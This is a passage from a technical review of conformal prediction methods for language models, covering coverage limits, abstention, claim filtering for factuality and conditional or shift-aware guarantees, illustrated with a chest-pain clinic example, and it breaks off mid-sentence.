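*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out the lowest error rate that a given number of samples can support. Suppose the clinic draws 20 answers to each of 299 calibration questions, and all 20 are wrong for 59 of the questions. The calibration rule counts the new question as one more possible failure, so the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 60/300, or 20%. In tests with five open models on six datasets, coverage generally missed the target when the chosen error rate was below this minimum and met it when the rate was above. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but by less with each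 addition.

The floor can be very high. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on four of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Questions with a correct answer among the samples | Coverage | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
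| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Only 2 of the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equaled the share of questions for which the model sampled at least one correct answer, so a better threshold could not have raised it. With the same number of samples, a larger model increased that share only a little, from 61% of all questions for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

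A clinic can anticipate this failure because the calibration set shows how often all the samples for a question are wrong. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples will include a correct answer. If the clinic calibrates only on questions that pass this filter, coverage among them lies between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share that passed by mistake. With an error rate $\alpha$ of 10% and a $\rho$ of 15%, coverage is between 75% and 85%. In the tests, coverage averaged 74% on the questions that passed and 65% on all questions, both far below the target.

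Noorani and colleagues restore the guarantee by allowing sets to include an extra candidate, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model did not give. They can then meet any target, and they try to include this candidate as rarely as possible.

To decide when to include it, they estimate the probability of answers that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. In the chest-tightness example, only muscle strain appeared exactly once in ten samples, so the estimate is 10%. They also derive an estimate of how much one more sample would lower that figure, which is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. Only acid reflux appeared exactly twice, so the estimated reduction is 2 × 1/100, or 2 percentage points. They stop sampling when the expected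 reduction becomes too small.

On school math problems with a target of 95%, 16% of the sets contained "everything else", compared with 70% for Quach and colleagues' method at the same average number of samples. On questions about geometric shapes with a target of 60%, the figures were 7% and 40%. Quach and colleagues did not design their method to use "everything else" as a candidate, so a fair comparison might show a smaller gap.

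Azizi got much worse results with the same idea. Across 29 combinations of model and dataset, Noorani and colleagues' rule declined to commit on 85% of questions, and a simple Good–Turing rule declined on 88%. The correct answer was missing in fewer than 40% of those cases. Azizi's own detector declined on 46% of questions and was right to do so 57% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the questions, since a 90% target on obscure facts is much harder to reach than a 60% target on shapes. But the Good–Turing estimate also fails in the same way as semantic entropy, because it is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer 50 times. Calibration still maintains coverage, but only by adding "everything else" to many sets that don't need it.

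### Declining to answer

A set that contains "everything else" gives the doctor little to act on, so the assistant might as well decline. In conformal abstention, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model gives a single answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines. Calibration sets the threshold so that

$$P(\text{the model answers and is wrong}) \le \alpha$$

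Suppose the clinic has 199 calibration patients and sets $\alpha$ at 5%. It picks the lowest threshold at which the assistant gives a wrong answer to at most 9 of them, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that this limit is less useful than it seems. Users can see whether the model has answered, so they want to know how often its answers are right. If the assistant answers for only 40 of the 199 patients and is wrong about 9, it meets the 5% limit because 9 is 4.5% of all the patients, but 22.5% of its answers are wrong.

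Conformal selection comes closer to what the doctor needs. It accepts some outputs from a batch while keeping the share of bad outputs among them below a limit on average. A second model predicts the quality of each output. The p-value of a new output is one plus the number of bad calibration outputs whose predicted quality is at least as high, all divided by $n+1$. If 3 of 99 calibration outputs fit that description, the p-value is 4%. A standard correction for multiple tests then determines how low the p-value must be for the output to be accepted.

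Ashby and colleagues report results for a 25% limit on the share of accepted outputs that are bad. On chest X-ray reports, the method accepted 60% of the good reports, and 23% of all the reports it accepted were bad. On two question-answering datasets, it accepted 89% of the good answers, and 21% of all the answers it accepted were bad. Both error rates were within the limit, but 25% is far too high for a clinic, and a stricter limit would mean accepting fewer good reports.

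An assistant can meet any such limit by declining every time. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) includes a refusal that always counts as correct, so that a safe output is always available. An error rate is therefore of little use to the clinic unless it also knows how often the assistant declines.

### What the size of a set shows

For a fixed model, score and error rate, a larger set means the model narrowed down the answer less. Li and colleagues found that stricter definitions of a correct answer generally required larger sets, and they recommend average set size as a measure of uncertainty. Ashby and colleagues describe two uses for set size. CP-Router sends a question to a cheap model if that model's set is small and to an expensive reasoning model otherwise, which saved tokens at similar accuracy. Another method chooses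 the next question to ask a patient by estimating which question's reply would shrink the set most.

The sizes of answer sets from different setups are not comparable. When Li and colleagues changed the components of their score, coverage stayed about the same but the sets became larger or smaller. A clinic that switches to a better score will see smaller sets even though the assistant itself has not improved.

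A small set is also weak evidence that the correct answer is in it. Qwen3-8B's sets averaged about 1.8 answers on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but they contained the correct answer 81% of the time on TriviaQA and 37% on SimpleQA. The model repeated itself on questions it could not answer. Even when overall coverage meets the target, it can differ between small and large sets. In the LLaMA-13B study, coverage was 92.3% overall but only 60% for the worst set size.

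The set also doesn't show why the model favored an answer, because the procedure reduces everything the model did to one score per candidate. Suppose the assistant ignores symptoms and relies on the name of the referring doctor, who sees mostly heart patients. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the calibration patients and the new patients come from the same mix of doctors, and the sets may even be small.

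## Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

A set of candidate answers suits a short question, such as what is causing the patient's chest tightness, but the doctor has no use for three alternative versions of the paragraph of reasons after the assistant's verdict, even if one of them is probably right. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) propose a method called conformal factuality, which keeps a single paragraph and deletes its most doubtful claims so that all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability.

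### Why deleting claims is like enlarging a set

Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm, in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A model that answers only "Kentucky" is also right, because the full answer entails it: if the full answer is true, "Kentucky" must be true too. Other statements, such as "Louisville" and "Lexington", also entail "Kentucky". Write $E(y)$ for the set of all statements that entail an answer $y$. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the full correct answer $y^*$:

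$$y^* \Rightarrow y \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y^* \in E(y)$$

The right-hand side is coverage, which conformal prediction already controls. "The United States" is vaguer than "Kentucky", so more statements entail it, and the set of those statements is more likely to contain the correct answer. Every statement entails an answer that makes no claims, so the method can meet any target by making the answer vague enough. The reader sees only the vaguer answer, so nobody has to list the statements in the set.

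In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto make answers vaguer only by deleting whole claims. If a model writes that Lincoln was born in Idaho, their filter can delete the birthplace but can't replace Idaho with "the United States".

### A paragraph with five claims

The procedure has five steps.

1. Have a language model split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim. One good score is the number of other answers to the same prompt that support it.
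3. Have someone mark every claim in the calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which all claims are true, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these thresholds and pick one by the same rule as for answer sets.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and have a language model join them into prose.

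The coverage proof also applies here. Suppose the clinic has 99 past paragraphs whose claims its doctors have checked, and scores each claim against ten other answers. The thresholds are 3 for a target of 80%, 6 for 90% and 9 for 95%.

| Claim about the 58-year-old | Score | True? | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking raises his risk of heart disease | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
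| Tightness on climbing stairs can be a sign of angina | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High cholesterol adds to his risk | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angina usually eases within minutes of resting | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Most men with these symptoms have a heart attack within a year | 2 | No | No | No | No |

For this patient, a threshold of 2 would have been enough to remove the only false claim. The higher thresholds come from other patients' paragraphs, where false claims scored higher, and here they also remove true claims.

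If the model repeats its mistakes across answers, the filter can delete true claims as well as false ones. At a target of 99%, the rule picks the highest of the 99 thresholds. If a single past paragraph contained a false claim that all ten other answers supported, the threshold would be 10. No claim can score above 10, so the filter would delete every claim for every patient. At a target of 90%, ten such paragraphs would have the same effect.

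### The original results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used three datasets: FActScore, which consists of requests for short biographies, NaturalQuestions, which consists of real Google searches, and MATH, which consists of competition problems. The share of answers with no false claim rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on MATH. The method removed about half the claims from the biographies and about a quarter from the search answers. On MATH, the first 15 points of improvement required removing only about a tenth of the claims.

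These results come from 50 answers per dataset, which the researchers labeled themselves after finding many errors in labels from crowd workers. They split the answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was on target, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A clinic that calibrated once on 25 answers could easily end up well below its target.

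Many of the filtered biographies are still useful. For example, filtering removes a Canadian journalist's birth date and prize nominations but keeps the description of his career. But it reduces a Colombian high jumper's biography to a statement that the model is uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine.

In one math problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit $i$ and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step and the final answer, leaving a correct partial solution with one power still to work out. Fortunately, the remaining steps still made sense without the removed step.

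### When one step rests on another

A filter that scores claims one by one can delete a sentence that a later one depends on. Suppose the assistant writes that the patient's tightness comes with effort and eases with rest, then writes that this pattern fits stable angina. If the filter deletes only the first sentence, "this pattern" refers to nothing, and the doctor can't check the conclusion.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) reports such gaps in filtered math solutions. One solution calculated the slope of a line in two ways and set the results equal. The older filter deleted one of the slope calculations but kept the equation. The paper's stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the remaining steps before it.

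To apply it, they have GPT-4o draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. A step is kept only if its score passes and every step it depends on is also kept. They also tried averaging a step's score with the median score of the steps that follow from it, so that confident conclusions add support to the steps behind them. Calibration works as before, except that an answer counts as correct only if it meets the stricter standard.

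On the math solutions from the original study, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Filtering also reduced errors when GPT tried the problems again. Its error rate was 28% when it solved them from scratch. When the researchers gave it text filtered at a target of 95% and asked it to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter but only to 26% with the older one.

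*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to a graph of the true dependencies between steps, which may be unavailable. This is only partly right, because the guarantee holds even with a bad graph if people judge whether the filtered text is coherent as a whole. The main harm in that case is that the filter deletes the wrong steps. But Rubin-Toles and colleagues also offer a kind of labeling that takes less work, in which people check each step assuming the steps before it are true, and with those labels the guarantee does depend on the graph. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical.

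### Training a better score

The frequency score also penalizes correct but unusual reasoning. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe a solution with 12 correct steps that uses Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely used in its other attempts. Key steps therefore had a frequency of zero, and at a target of 94% the coherent filter deleted all 12 steps, while their own method kept nine.

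The method trains a small scoring model to keep as many true steps as possible after filtering, using 30 features of each step, including its frequency, position and connections in the graph. Ordinary training depends on how a slight change in the scores affects the result, but a hard threshold either keeps or deletes a step, so a slight change usually has no effect. During training, the method therefore replaces each hard decision with a smooth approximation, such as a probability of keeping the step. Afterward, it uses the trained scores in the original filter, so the guarantee still applies.

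The table shows the results on 202 math problems, which GPT-5 mini solved in an average of 7.3 steps.

| Target | Steps kept, frequency score | Steps kept, trained score | Answers meeting the standard, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 96.6% |
| 95% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 95.6% |
| 94% | 1.74 | 3.56 | 94.1% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.6% |

The improvement is large, and targets were missed by at most half a point. However, 81% of the solutions had no errors before any steps were removed, and raising that share to 90% with the older score meant removing more than half of all steps. Even with the trained score, fewer than two steps remain at 97%, and none remain at 98% or 99%. On a second dataset with shorter reasoning, the frequency score sometimes did better.

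Another concern is that the trained score can rely heavily on features that don't measure whether a step is right. For one of the rescued steps, about 60% of the total score came from its connections to other steps and its position in the solution. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not generalize to reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

### Stopping before the error

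The methods so far are applied after the model has finished. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, check the reasoning as the model generates it and stop when a risk score crosses the calibrated threshold. The score combines a learned estimate of the risk that the reasoning so far contains an error with a fixed penalty for each step. The penalty has to be large enough that the score never falls as steps are added, or the score could cross the threshold and then drop back below it.

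When set to produce outputs with no false steps 90% of the time, the method kept 35% of the steps on MATH, 27% on school math problems and 25% on general knowledge questions. Between 89.9% and 92.1% of outputs had no false steps. Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output contains every correct step with 90% probability. This version removes only 4% to 10% of the steps and leaves about half a false step per answer on average. It is better suited to a model that will continue the reasoning than to a doctor who will act on the answer.

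The paper also measures whether stopping early to rethink improves the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on school math, stopping early corrected 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones, while filtering after the fact corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. Stopping early is clearly better than filtering, but it may still be worse than leaving the model alone. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, correcting 43% of the other 20 gains about 9 answers, and spoiling 16% of the 80 loses about 13. The paper reports an average improvement in reasoning accuracy of 18.77%, but this figure is the percentage corrected minus the percentage spoiled, which are percentages of different totals, averaged over three models and two datasets.

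### Correct because empty

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so every method above that promises no false claims counts it as correct. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two ways of meeting the target:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{not empty}) \times P(\text{all claims supported} \mid \text{not empty})$$

They tested the small model GPT-6 Luna as an agent that searches Wikipedia before it answers. These are the approximate results per 100 questions from Natural Questions:

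| | No filter | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| All claims supported | 65 | 15 |
| At least one unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 83 |

The filter exceeds its target, with 98 of 100 answers counted as correct, but the user gets 15 good answers instead of 65. Among the non-empty answers, 89% are fully supported, below the 95% a user might expect. Results are better on trivia questions, where about half the answers are non-empty and 96% of those are fully supported.

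Part of the loss comes from the setup. The score is a crude test of truth because it measures only how similar a claim is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the search query. With only 30 calibration questions, a single odd claim sets the threshold at a 95% target. A larger calibration set and a better score would probably leave fewer answers empty. But Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two older models, which kept 4–31% of their claims at the same target.

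*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this problem. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model reference texts along with the question. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and a companion measure computes factuality over those answers alone. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. In the clinic's table, the 95% filter leaves only the claim that smoking raises the patient's risk. The filtered answer is true and not empty, but the doctor can't learn from it why the assistant rated this man's risk as high.

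An answer can also be insufficient because the model never wrote the necessary information. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a conditional version, the share of initially sufficient answers that are still sufficient after filtering. It was at least as high as the unconditional figure throughout, so some of the insufficiency came from the original answers rather than the filter.

The tests cover biographies, competition math and search questions, with reference texts that contain or lead to the answer. This is easier than real use, where a search can return the wrong page. Even so, every scoring method kept few of the true claims at strict targets, and many answers ended up empty.

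### Calibrating on the wrong claims

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter on claims that differed from the calibration claims. In one experiment, they set the threshold using the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled in 2024, then applied it to answers from small open models. Factuality fell below the target in many cases, especially at strict levels, with a large drop on math. When the calibration claims came from the same model as the test answers, factuality stayed near the target. Some scoring methods seemed to work despite the mismatch with one model but failed with another.

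The comparison may overstate the effect of switching models. People labeled the GPT-4 claims, while another model, GPT-5 nano, labeled the test claims, so different labeling standards could explain part of the drop. Either way, the clinic has to calibrate again when the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant or when the clinic changes who labels the claims.

In the other experiment, GPT-5 nano rewrote a share of the true claims as plausible falsehoods and kept only those it rated as ones it might have produced itself. When Chen and colleagues inserted these distractors into 10%, 25% or 50% of the claims, factuality fell sharply, and it fell further as the share rose. This is unsurprising, because adding falsehoods only to the test answers breaks exchangeability by design. The more informative result came from adding distractors to the calibration set too. Once it contained enough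 of them, factuality returned to the target, but the non-empty rate dropped steeply. The scores did not separate the distractors from true claims, so the filter had to remove nearly all claims to remove the distractors.

### Cheaper ways to score claims

Larger scoring models were not reliably better. Chen and colleagues found that the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 preserved useful answers just as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. Asking the scoring model for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging five scores helped. Having the model reason step by step did not consistently help, but giving it the reference text helped it keep more of the true claims.

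Much smaller entailment models, which are trained only to judge whether one text supports another, were often good enough as scorers. On biographies, one with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models that Chen and colleagues used. On math, the language models kept more of the true claims, perhaps because a correct step doesn't have to resemble anything in the reference text.

The paper reports that an entailment model uses over a hundred times less computation than a language model. Its own estimates support that only for the largest model listed, DeepSeek-R1, where the reduction is about 300-fold. The reduction is about 29-fold and 67-fold for the two language models tested as scorers in its efficiency experiment. A clinic that has reliable reference texts, such as treatment guidelines, could still start with an entailment model.

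### What the doctor can conclude from the filtered text

Suppose the doctor sees the three claims that remain after filtering at the 90% level. If the calibration was sound, about nine in ten of the clinic's filtered paragraphs contain no false claim. Like the guarantee for answer sets, this is an average over patients. It covers whole paragraphs, including empty ones, so it doesn't mean that each claim is 90% likely to be true. The method uses the same threshold for every patient, although newer work, such as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), adapts it to the prompt.

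She also can't tell what is missing or why. The filter removed the claim that angina eases with rest because few other answers mentioned it, and the claim about heart attacks because it was false. Both claims got low scores, and the scores don't distinguish between these reasons.

Deleting claims can also change a text's message even when every remaining sentence is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 answered a question about John Estes by listing four people with that name, but the filtered version describes only a blues guitarist, so a reader would no longer suspect there might be others. In a clinic, the filter could keep a claim that aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack and delete a less common warning about stomach bleeding. Showing the deleted claims in gray, marked as unconfirmed, would avoid this problem without affecting the guarantee for the claims that were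 kept.

The guarantee counts a claim as "true" if the labeler accepted it. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as true, while Chen and colleagues told their labeler to reject anything ambiguous. Rehman and Yeh had each model check its own claims. Chen and colleagues checked their labeler against two graduate students on 200 claims. It agreed with each student about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. So the labeler is about as good as one student, but the standard is loose, because two people who each marked a random 80% of claims as true would agree 68% of the time.

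Small disagreements add up over a paragraph. If the doctor would reject 3% of the claims the labeler accepts, and these are spread at random, she would find an error in about 14% of the five-claim paragraphs the labeler considers fully correct. The clinic should therefore have its own doctors label the calibration claims, using a written rule for opinions and recommendations, and have two of them label the same sample to see how often they disagree.

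## Checking that a conformal guarantee holds in use

Because the 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over patients, it can hide a group that does badly. Suppose 90% of the clinic's questions are routine and 10% are about rare conditions. The sets contain the correct answer for 96% of the routine questions but only 36% of the rare ones. Total coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.90$$

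so the guarantee holds, even though nearly two in three patients with a rare condition get a set without the correct answer. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal. A conditional guarantee holds for each kind of case.

### No method can promise 90% for every patient

Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can achieve the ideal of 90% coverage for every possible description of a patient and still produce useful sets. For an input that will practically never recur, a method with this coverage has to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. With four possible causes of chest tightness, the sets would contain at least 3.6 causes on average, no fewer than sets built from random scores.

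No calibration patient has exactly the same description as the new patient, so the data can't rule out that this description is an exception. If hundreds of patients shared one description, the clinic could calibrate on them alone, and the theorem would not apply.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied the weaker requirement that coverage be right in every group above a certain size, however the group is defined. A crude way to get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, when predicting numbers, no method can do essentially better, and a 99% target makes the prediction sets very large.

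Their result covers every possible group, including arbitrary ones no doctor would care about. The clinic can do better if it names the important groups in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several guarantees of this kind as partial ways around the impossibility.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% also averages over possible calibration sets, and statisticians know exactly how much coverage varies between them. With 99 independent cases and no tied scores, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90%. Its standard deviation follows from a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024):

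$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{101}} \approx 0.03$$

About one in six clinics that followed the procedure correctly would have true coverage below 87%, and they could not tell this from their calibration data.

A clinic that wants at least 90% coverage from its own threshold can choose a higher one. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), if the threshold is the $k$th smallest of $n$ calibration scores, coverage follows Beta($k$, $n-k+1$). With 99 cases, using the 95th score instead of the 90th gives a true coverage of at least 90% for 97% of calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, moving from the 901st score to about the 916th achieves this for 95% of calibration sets. A small clinic therefore has to enlarge its answer sets much more to get this protection.

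### Guarantees for chosen groups

The simplest way to protect patients with rare conditions is to calibrate on them separately and give them their own threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also describes a version that groups cases by the correct answer. The clinic could use it to get 90% coverage among patients who really are at high risk. The clinic doesn't know a new patient's true risk, so it would check "high risk" against the threshold from past high-risk patients and "low risk" against the threshold from past low-risk patients.

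The fewer calibration cases a group has, the more its true coverage depends on which cases happened to be drawn. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 6 percentage points with 20 cases in the group, and with fewer than nine, every prediction set must include every possible answer.

Separate thresholds are also awkward when groups overlap, as they do for an older woman with a rare condition. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, instead make the threshold a function of the patient's features. They fit this function to the calibration scores by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. In the notation for answer sets, their guarantee is

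$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in a chosen family}$$

If $f(X)$ is 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, the equation means that coverage among women is exactly $1-\alpha$. If the family also includes similar functions for older patients and for patients with rare conditions, the equation holds for all three groups at once.

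Cherian and colleagues applied this to filtering claims. They had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of 8,516 people and measured each person's fame by their Wikipedia page views. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with fame. Their method brought the error rate close to the target at every level of fame by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. They had to allow up to three false claims per biography, because their scores didn't separate true claims from false ones well enough to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

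### Letting the stated level vary

Cherian and colleagues also propose varying the level of the guarantee from one answer to the next. In their example, someone asks GPT-3.5 how often a shingles vaccine is required. Filtering at 90% removes nearly the whole answer. Their method lowers the level to 63%, which keeps nearly all of the answer, and shows the reader that number.

They tested this on medical questions, choosing each level so that at least 70% of the claims would usually remain. The levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of false claims. Reporting a variable level is more honest than returning an empty answer, but a doctor who reads a paragraph marked 63% should expect a false claim in more than a third of such paragraphs. "False" also has a weak meaning here, because it means only that GPT-3.5 judged a claim to be unsupported by a reference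 answer, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

Better scores reduce the need for such compromises. When Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores, the share of claims kept at the 90% level rose from 24% to 39%.

### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Both approaches so far need someone to name the groups or features. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* learns from the text of the prompt instead. It turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a small network uses the vector to estimate a suitable threshold for that prompt. The method divides the scores by this estimate and then calibrates a single threshold on separate data. The marginal guarantee holds even if the network's estimates are poor.

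The table shows the share of Gemma 3 12B's filtered answers that contained only true claims when the target was 80%. The bottom row covers all eight categories in the test.

| | One threshold | Adaptive | Separate threshold per category | Cherian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
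| Average distance from target, in points | 6.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.12 |

The adaptive method nearly matches separate calibration without using the category labels. But these figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and a clinic calibrates only once. For artworks, the result had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across splits, up from 4.3 with one threshold. Part of that variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per category, but a single calibration could still easily miss the target by several points.

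Adapting the threshold also doesn't make the filter remove fewer claims overall. With or without the adaptive step, the filter removed roughly 80–90% of the claims in every category, including about 81% of the true ones. Adapting the threshold mostly moves deletions from categories where the filter was too strict to those where it was too lenient.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, adapt the threshold for sets of sampled answers. A second model scores each sample, and the threshold depends on how difficult the question appears to be, judged from the samples themselves. On trivia questions with a 70% target, a single threshold gave 69.5% coverage overall but only 49.3% in the worse of two groups. The cautious version of their method, which aims slightly above the target, raised that to 69.2%, and the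 average set grew only from 0.90 answers to 0.99. (An average below one means that some sets were empty.)

Most of the improvement seems to come from learning a threshold rather than from the conformal correction. A learned threshold without the correction reached 68.7% in the worse group, and its difference from the corrected version is well within the variation between splits. Ye and colleagues also defined the two groups with the same features the threshold uses, which favors their method. With simpler features, the cautious version reached only 53% and 57%.

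On school math with a 95% target, the basic method raised coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups from 79.9% to 88.5% and cut the average set from 4.73 answers to 2.35. Coverage in that group is still below 95%, partly because the guarantee applies to smooth functions of difficulty and not to the five groups. Always showing only the best-scored answer gave 86.5% coverage in the worst group and 96.4% overall, so a user would gain little from the larger sets.

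### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Every guarantee above assumes that the calibration data and new cases are exchangeable. This assumption fails when a clinic takes on a different kind of patient, changes the instructions in the prompt, gets a new model version from the vendor or changes its rule for labeling answers as correct. The tests with mismatched calibration claims and inserted falsehoods were deliberate violations of this assumption.

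Choosing which cases to check based on the output has the same effect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get a single answer, which is correct for 95% of them, and 200 get a larger set, which contains the correct answer for 70%. Overall coverage is 90%. If the doctors confirm the diagnosis only when the set is large, coverage in the clinic's records will be 70%. If the clinic calibrates on those records, its sets will be larger than necessary for everyone else. If the doctors check only the single answers, they will measure 95% coverage and could miss a real decline.

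Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how a change of subject affects coverage. For each of 16 open models of the Llama 2 generation, they calibrated on exam questions from one subject and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and below it on more than half the pairs for several models.

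#### Reweighting

If only the mix of cases changes, the clinic can correct for it by giving each calibration case a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common cases like } x \text{ are now}}{\text{how common they were in the calibration set}}$$

Suppose rare conditions rise from 10% to 25% of the clinic's questions. With the old threshold, coverage falls to 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 36% = 81%, although nothing has changed within either group. The clinic gives each rare case a weight of 2.5 and each routine case a weight of 0.83, then picks the threshold from the weighted scores. The price is a smaller effective sample:

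$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the calibration set had 900 routine cases and 100 rare ones, the 1,000 reweighted cases carry about as much information as 800 unweighted ones. Reweighting restores 90% coverage for the new mix as a whole but doesn't guarantee it for the rare cases. A guarantee for each group would have made reweighting unnecessary, because 90% coverage in both groups gives 90% in any mix of them.

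With free text, nobody knows how common each kind of prompt is. Lin and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts and turn its estimated odds into weights. This requires a batch of new prompts but not their correct answers. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and the sets grew modestly. Coverage improved most where the standard method had done worst, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that their method responds to the change of subject and doesn't just enlarge every set. This evidence is weak, because enlarging every set would also help most where coverage was lowest. A better test would compare their method with the standard method set to a stricter coverage target.

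Reweighting also assumes that similar prompts still get similar scores. It can't correct for the vendor replacing the model, because the calibration scores came from the old one.

#### Slow drift

For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates describe using only the most recent cases, or multiplying each case's weight by 0.99 for every case that has come in since. Coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

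where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the share of the total weight that goes to case $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the distribution behind that case is from today's. If $\epsilon_i$ is 0.05 for every case, a 90% guarantee drops to about 80%. Nobody can observe $\epsilon_i$, so the formula supports favoring recent cases but doesn't give the clinic a number it can quote. Old cases also soon stop counting. With a factor of 0.99, the effective sample never exceeds about 199, however many patients the clinic has labeled.

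#### Updating as labels arrive

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the clinic can adjust as it goes. Campos and colleagues list a 2021 method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès among the extensions for data that are not exchangeable. It changes the working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each patient:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points. Adding up the steps over $T$ patients gives

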